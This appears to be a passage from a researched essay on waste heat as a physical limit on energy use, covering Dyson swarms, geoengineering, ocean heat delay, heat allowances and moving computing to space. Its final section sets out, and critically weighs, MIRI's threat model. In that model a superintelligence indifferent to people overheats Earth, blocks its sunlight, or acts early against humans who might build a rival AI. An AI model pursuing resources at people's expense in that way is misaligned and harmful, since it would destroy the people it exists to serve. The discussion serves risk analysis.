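- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The machines would then finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of it in the last four years. A collector would take less than three days to gather as much energy as was used to produce it, so the five-year processing time largely determines the length of the project. Doubling the processing time would nearly double the total. Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions approximations and expect exponential growth to make the details unimportant. Their plan requires factories that can build more factories without human labour, which they think people could develop over the next few millennia.

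The energy needed to dismantle Mercury is not a strong objection to the plan, because the growing swarm would supply it. The astronomer Phil Plait raised this objection to a popular version of the plan, putting the energy at 2 × 10^30 J, according to *Let's destroy Mercury and build a Dyson sphere*. His figure is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's own, and the Sun emits that much in about an hour and a half.

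Heat is a harder problem, as the title of the critique *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests. Launching uses a tenth of the energy in the plan, which leaves about 1.6 × 10^31 J for everything else. If only 1% of that became heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,200 K to radiate it away, which is above iron's boiling point of about 3,100 K. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K would extend the work to about 1,200 years, unless the launched material carried much of the heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core but do not solve it.

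Their plan also covers only the collectors. Radiating the Sun's whole output at 300 K would take 20 times the area of their swarm. At 2 kg per square metre, the low end of Turyshev's range for satellites, the radiators alone would have five times the mass of Mercury.

A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* who rebuilt the model also thinks Mercury is unlikely to be dismantled. He tried using asteroids instead and placing the swarm closer to the Sun, but has not published the results. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. Still, a swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply 19 billion times today's primary power, so a civilisation could gain enormously without finishing the project.

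The owners would have to maintain whatever they built. Project Dyson (2026), a hobby site, summarises work by Brian Lacki, who expects collisions to destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years.

### Earth inside a swarm

A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block Earth's sunlight. The energy would still arrive, but as infrared from the swarm, which plants cannot use. The builders could avoid this by leaving a gap in the swarm between Earth and the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 850,000 km wide and would take up roughly a seventy-thousandth of the swarm's area.

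A swarm outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth but would also send heat inwards. The solar-cell researcher Ian Marius Peters found that a complete sphere of solar panels there would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A sphere at 1 AU would be at about 400 K, and pv magazine reports that this temperature would limit the panels' efficiency to 25%. A larger sphere would be cooler but need more material.

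*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) also describes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU from the Sun, which would need 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon. Its panels would cover 22% of the sphere and turn 4% of the Sun's output into 1.56 × 10^25 W of electricity, about 800 billion times the world's current primary power use. The sphere would warm Earth by less than 3 K, whereas releasing only about 1,800 TW of waste heat on Earth would warm it by 3 K.

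The low warming depends on how the panels shed their heat. Panels that radiated equally from both faces would send Earth about 33 W per square metre of its surface, enough for 10 K of warming even without climate feedbacks. Most of the heat therefore has to leave through the outer face, and Peters's design uses a black outer layer for cooling. He told pv magazine that conservation of energy was enough to answer all the relevant questions, so the estimate probably leaves out climate feedbacks, which would nearly triple the warming.

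### Why a swarm would be many computers

Light takes 29 minutes to cross the 300 K sphere and more than four hours to cross the 100 K one. A chip running at 2 billion cycles per second completes over 3 trillion cycles in 29 minutes. As Sandberg points out, the same delay matters more for a faster computer. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, 29 minutes would feel like more than 50 years.

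Builders can shorten the delay by packing computers closer together. Signals can cross a group of computers 300 km wide in a millisecond. But at 300 K, such a group can radiate at most about 130 TW, because all its heat has to pass through a sphere of that width. Using the Sun's whole output would take about 3 trillion such groups. A group ten times as wide could radiate 100 times as much heat, but its signals would take ten times as long to cross.

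A swarm would therefore work as a huge number of separate computers that occasionally exchange results. Communication delays would not reduce the total number of operations if the computers worked on independent jobs, but they would badly slow a calculation in which every step needed results from the whole swarm, such as training one AI model by today's methods. When a reader said that a larger brain would think more slowly, Bradbury agreed in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (Bradbury, 1999) that growing larger brings "diminishing returns on investment".

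### Looking for the heat of other swarms

Astronomers have not confirmed any Dyson spheres. According to Wright, only three space telescopes, IRAS, AKARI and WISE, have surveyed the whole sky at the infrared wavelengths where most spheres would glow. In 2009, Richard Carrigan published the first thorough search, using 250,000 sources that IRAS had detected. Centauri Dreams reports that he looked for complete and partial spheres at 100 to 600 K. After he excluded natural objects that resemble spheres, very few candidates remained, all of them ambiguous. IRAS could have detected a sphere with the Sun's output up to about 1,000 light years away, a region with about a million Sun-like stars.

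Warm dust makes the search difficult because it also absorbs starlight and radiates it as infrared. IRAS found about a million sources, and Dyson told OpenMind that they included young stars still surrounded by dust. He concluded that the search had failed because natural sources were so common. Wright notes that even a clear excess of infrared would not prove that a civilisation existed unless there were also some other trace of technology.

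The lack of a confirmed sphere is weak evidence about whether anyone could build one, though finding one would settle the question. A million stars is a tiny sample of the roughly 250 billion in the Milky Way, and technological civilisations may be much rarer than one per million stars. Some might exist but not want to build a swarm. Carrigan's search could also have missed a swarm that captured little of its star's light or was colder than 100 K.

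## Whether the heat ceiling could be raised, shared or ignored

Industry on Earth would reach the heat ceiling long before anyone could surround the Sun with collectors. The ceiling depends partly on how much warming people accept, and no treaty limits waste heat. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C, but governments' pledges under it concern greenhouse gases. The ceiling also depends on how much sunlight Earth absorbs, which people could change.

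### Making room by reflecting sunlight

The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, treats the planet's temperature as a balance between the energy Earth gains and the energy it loses. Reflecting 1% of the roughly 122,000 TW of sunlight that Earth absorbs would remove about 1,200 TW, or 2.4 W per square metre. Earth could then take on 1,200 TW of waste heat, 60 times the world's primary power use, without its average temperature rising. The waste heat needed to cause 1 K of warming would increase from 590 TW to about 1,800 TW.

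A growing industry would use up this threefold increase in about 55 years if its energy use rose 2% a year, in nearly eight years at 15%, and in less than two if it doubled every year. The same cooling is also needed to counter greenhouse warming, since the net human forcing of 2.72 W per square metre is already more than a 1% reflection would offset.

The cheapest method is probably to have aircraft release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Droplets from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree. Reflecting 1% of absorbed sunlight would take very roughly 15 to 30 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year, as much as one to two Pinatubo eruptions, because the droplets fall out within a year or two. Larger amounts work less well per tonne, since the droplets merge into bigger ones that reflect less light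 and fall sooner. The droplets also damage the ozone layer.

Brightening the ground takes a great deal of land, though it needs no constant supply of particles. Suppose a white covering raised a desert's albedo from 0.3 to 0.8 where sunlight averages 240 W per square metre. Each square metre would reflect another 120 W, of which about 90 W would escape to space. Offsetting 1,200 TW would take 13 million square kilometres, almost one and a half times the area of the Sahara, and the covering would have to be kept free of dust. Cities are too small to offset that much heat. Raising the albedo of every town and other built-up area by 0.1 would offset only about 20 TW, roughly equal to today's primary power.

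Some materials cool themselves by radiating at wavelengths of about 8 to 13 micrometres, an "infrared window" in which clear air absorbs little. They cool roofs well, but ordinary ground already radiates strongly in this window, so most of the benefit to the planet comes from the sunlight they reflect. Hot radiators would help slightly more. A panel at 350 K emits about 460 W per square metre more than the ground it covers, but even under a clear, dry sky only about 140 W of that would go straight to space. The air would absorb the rest, and wind would carry additional heat from the panel into the air. This method could therefore send less than a third of a data centre's heat straight to space.

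A sunshade could block some sunlight before it reached Earth. It would best sit about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun, where a spacecraft can keep pace with the planet. Blocking 1% of the sunlight from there would take about 1.5 million square kilometres of film. At an assumed 10 grams per square metre, the film would weigh 15 million tonnes, slightly less than the satellites for 1 TW of orbital computing would weigh by SpaceX's claims. It would offset 1,200 TW of waste heat on Earth. If launches became cheap enough for orbital computing on that scale, sunshades could make room for far more computing per tonne than data-centre satellites could provide. Nobody has built a shade that light, counting the equipment to steer it, and reaching that distance takes more fuel than reaching low orbit. But a shade ten times heavier would still make room for roughly a hundred times as much computing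 per tonne as the satellites would provide.

Reflecting sunlight would not restore the original climate. It would cool the planet by day and mostly in summer, while machines also release heat at night and in winter. Rainfall would probably decrease too. Sunlight powers the evaporation that carries about 80 W per square metre from Earth's surface. Replacing 2.4 W per square metre of that sunlight with heat released into the air could cut average rainfall by up to 3%, even if the temperature stayed the same. Data centres that cooled themselves by evaporating water would put some of the moisture back into the air.

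### How long the ocean delays warming

Waste heat of 590 TW would take about 300 years to warm the whole ocean by 1 K, even if none of it escaped to space. The surface would warm much sooner because the top 75 metres or so mix readily, and that layer alone would take only about six years. A common simplified climate model therefore divides the ocean in two:

**C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T_deep)**

F is the added heat per square metre, T is the warming at the surface and T_deep is the warming of the deep ocean. The upper layer's warming rate depends on F minus the heat that escapes to space (λT) and the heat that sinks into deep water (γ times the difference between T and T_deep). The upper layer's heat capacity, C, is about 8 watt-years per square metre per kelvin, and the deep ocean's is about 100. A typical value of γ is 0.7 W/m²/K.

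With these values, machines releasing a constant 590 TW would cause about 0.6 K of warming in the first ten to fifteen years and the remaining 0.4 K over centuries. The table shows the warming if output grows steadily instead.

| Growth in waste heat | Warming when output reaches 590 TW | Further time until 1 K | Output at that time | Eventual warming if output then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
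| 2% a year | 0.6 K | 23 years | 940 TW | 1.6 K |
| 15% a year | 0.4 K | 6.7 years | 1,500 TW | 2.5 K |
| Doubling every year | 0.2 K | 2.7 years | 3,800 TW | 6.4 K |

The ocean delays warming, which is useful when growth is slow but dangerous when it is fast. If output doubled every year, people who waited for 1 K of warming before acting would already have an industry more than six times too large. They could still avoid most of the remaining warming by turning machines off.

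The delay is also short if reflection stops suddenly, for instance because a war grounds the aircraft that release the particles. With 1,200 TW of waste heat no longer offset, the model gives about 0.9 K of warming in five years and 1.2 K in ten, several times the present pace. Shutting down 1,200 TW of machinery would prevent this warming, but if the world had grown to use the full 1,800 TW, it would have to give up two-thirds of its power at short notice.

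### Dividing one allowance

Heat released in one country eventually warms every country. A country that expands its industry keeps the benefits and bears only part of the harm, so each has a reason to release more than its share. Dividing 590 TW equally among 8.2 billion people would give each about 72 kW, thirty times today's average. The United States would get about 25 TW under an equal division, or about 90 TW if countries received shares in proportion to their current energy use.

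An allowance would have to count the heat a country adds to the planet, because the electricity it generates is a poor measure of that heat. A country that added one terawatt of heat could generate about a third of a terawatt of electricity from nuclear power, but about two terawatts from solar panels on temperate farmland. Countries that brightened their deserts or paid for a sunshade might also expect credit. Large-scale cheating would be hard, because a terawatt is the output of about a thousand large reactors, which satellites could detect.

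Zhu and Zhu propose judging computing by how much heat it eliminates elsewhere for each joule it releases, which they call its "exchange rate". They describe four paths. Without AI, energy use rises with the economy until it reaches the planet's limit. On the "centrist" path, AI makes the economy more efficient and society uses the saved energy to run more AI, which keeps total heat near today's level. "Environmentalists" would leave some of the saved energy unused, so total heat would fall. "Accelerationists" would regard any unused room below the limit as wasted computing capacity and grow until they had almost reached the limit.

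The choice between the centrist and environmentalist paths matters little for the heat ceiling, because both stay at or below about 20 TW, some 3% of what would cause 1 K of warming. Computing cannot keep saving many times the energy it uses for long, because at the paper's illustrative rate of ten joules saved per joule of computing, 2 TW of computers would save all the energy the world now uses. Of the three paths with AI, only the accelerationist one would therefore require countries to share out the heat allowance, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

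Agreement on a limit might still be possible, because a limit need not keep anyone poor. *The industrial explosion* argues that abundant robot labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comforts of the very wealthy. Ten times today's physical output would take about 200 TW at today's efficiency, well below 590 TW. Rivals competing for power are harder to satisfy, because each wants more than the other.

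Deciding whether to reflect sunlight would raise the same problem. A country could release particles on its own, and others would suffer any loss of rain. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) urges decision-makers to consider how different kinds of security affect one another. It defines international security as the balance among military, political, economic and environmental security, and "planetary security" more broadly, to include Earth's natural systems and human technology and industry. An industry that needed reflection to keep the planet habitable would weaken both, since an attack on the aircraft or sunshade would threaten everyone.

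### The pressure to move industry off Earth

*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls waste heat the physical limit that is "toughest to engineer your way out of". Wiblin and Harris are summarising the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that once machines can copy themselves and do all the work, the economy grows until Earth can't shed the heat, which gives the owners a reason to move elsewhere. Computers are easy to move because they can send back results such as the designs of new drugs. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity for shedding heat as Earth does.

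The limit is closer than the summary suggests. The summary describes an economy that produces more heat than Earth radiates, which is about 120,000 TW, but adding even 1% to that would warm Earth by 2 K. Shulman's energy budget is also generous. He suggests that harvesting 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth could give each person a million watts, enough to run 50,000 computers as efficient as a human brain, which uses 20 W. For today's population, that comes to 8,200 TW. If this energy came from non-solar sources, it would be 14 times the 590 TW of heat that causes 1 K of warming. An equal share of that 590 TW would still run 3,600 such computers per person.

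Like Binder, Shulman doubts that countries would hold back, because any country could gain wealth and perhaps military dominance by becoming a haven for automated industry. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which has built cities quickly by welcoming foreign investment. This is a good argument against one country holding back alone, but a haven's heat would also warm its neighbours, which would give them reason to stop it.

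Moving computers off Earth reduces the planet's heat load only if they go far enough away. In a low dawn–dusk orbit, they could heat the planet more than the same computers on the ground. Launching them also takes energy, which Zhu and Zhu call a "heat debt". One Starship flight releases about 5 × 10^13 J and could carry about 5.6 MW of computing by SpaceX's figures. In an orbit from which almost no heat reached Earth, those computers would take a little over three months to spare the planet as much heat as the launch released. Ownership would remain a problem in space. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names the division of newly valuable resources beyond Earth as one of the challenges that advanced AI would bring.

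### An AI that does not need a cool planet

Chips commonly run at 80 °C, while maize yields fall when the air is much above 30 °C. An industry run by machines for machines could therefore continue on a planet too hot for people. Its limit would be the amount of waste heat that triggers a runaway greenhouse effect, which is 20,000 TW or more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think AI could take this path. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as Lawfare quotes it. In their view, developers train AI systems without being able to choose what those systems end up wanting. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that very capable systems would rearrange the world for their own purposes and "we die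 as a side effect".

In an interview reported in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky named heat as one such side effect. He said that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" if an AI keeps building fusion plants and computing centres, because Earth can radiate only a limited amount of heat.

*Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AI might not stop sooner because it would probably have many goals, and at least one of them could always be served by more resources. An AI that wanted only a red car could spend energy on making sure the car was red and defending it from paint. Even an AI content with a few solar systems would begin on Earth, and the simplest way to reach the others would be to use up Earth's resources and leave the planet uninhabitable.

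An AI could get far more energy in space than on Earth, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this alone would not make it spare Earth, because doing so would still mean giving up some energy. He calculates that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight would lose the AI 4.5 × 10^-10 of its energy, and compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77.18. The actual loss would be larger, because the Sun is a wide disc and the gap has to let light through from all of it. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would take up about a seventy-thousandth of the area, equivalent to asking the man for about $2.4 million. An indifferent AI might refuse to give up even that small a share, but an AI that cared about people even slightly could easily agree.

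Overheating Earth would also gain the AI little time. Going from 590 TW to 20,000 TW takes about five doublings, or five years if industry doubles every year. An AI that planned to expand across the galaxy could spend those years building in space instead. This argument is weaker if the AI has a rival, since a lead of a few years could decide which of them survived.

Heat would not necessarily stop such an AI, either. If it did not need plants, it could block all of Earth's sunlight with a sunshade. The planet could then radiate about 120,000 TW of waste heat at its present temperature, 200 times the amount that would now cause 1 K of warming. People would die from the loss of sunlight and food.

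Yudkowsky's claim about heat needs several things to be true together:

- Someone builds an AI that can run mines, factories and power stations without people, and nobody can stop it.
- The AI gives people's survival no weight, or almost none.
- At least one of its goals always benefits from more energy.
- It builds thousands of terawatts of non-solar power on Earth before moving most of its industry to space.
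- It lets the planet warm instead of reflecting enough sunlight to keep people alive.

Physics allows this outcome. Going from 20 TW to the 7,100 TW that would make most of the planet too hot for people takes eight to nine doublings, which an automated economy might manage within a decade or two. But we can't infer from the heat balance what an AI would want. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act soon. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree a superintelligence could and would seek to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether people would die out.

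The larger argument does not depend on heat. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives another reason for an AI to act against people, which is that they might build a second superintelligence that competed with it. An AI worried about this would have reason to act at once, years before its power stations could warm the planet.
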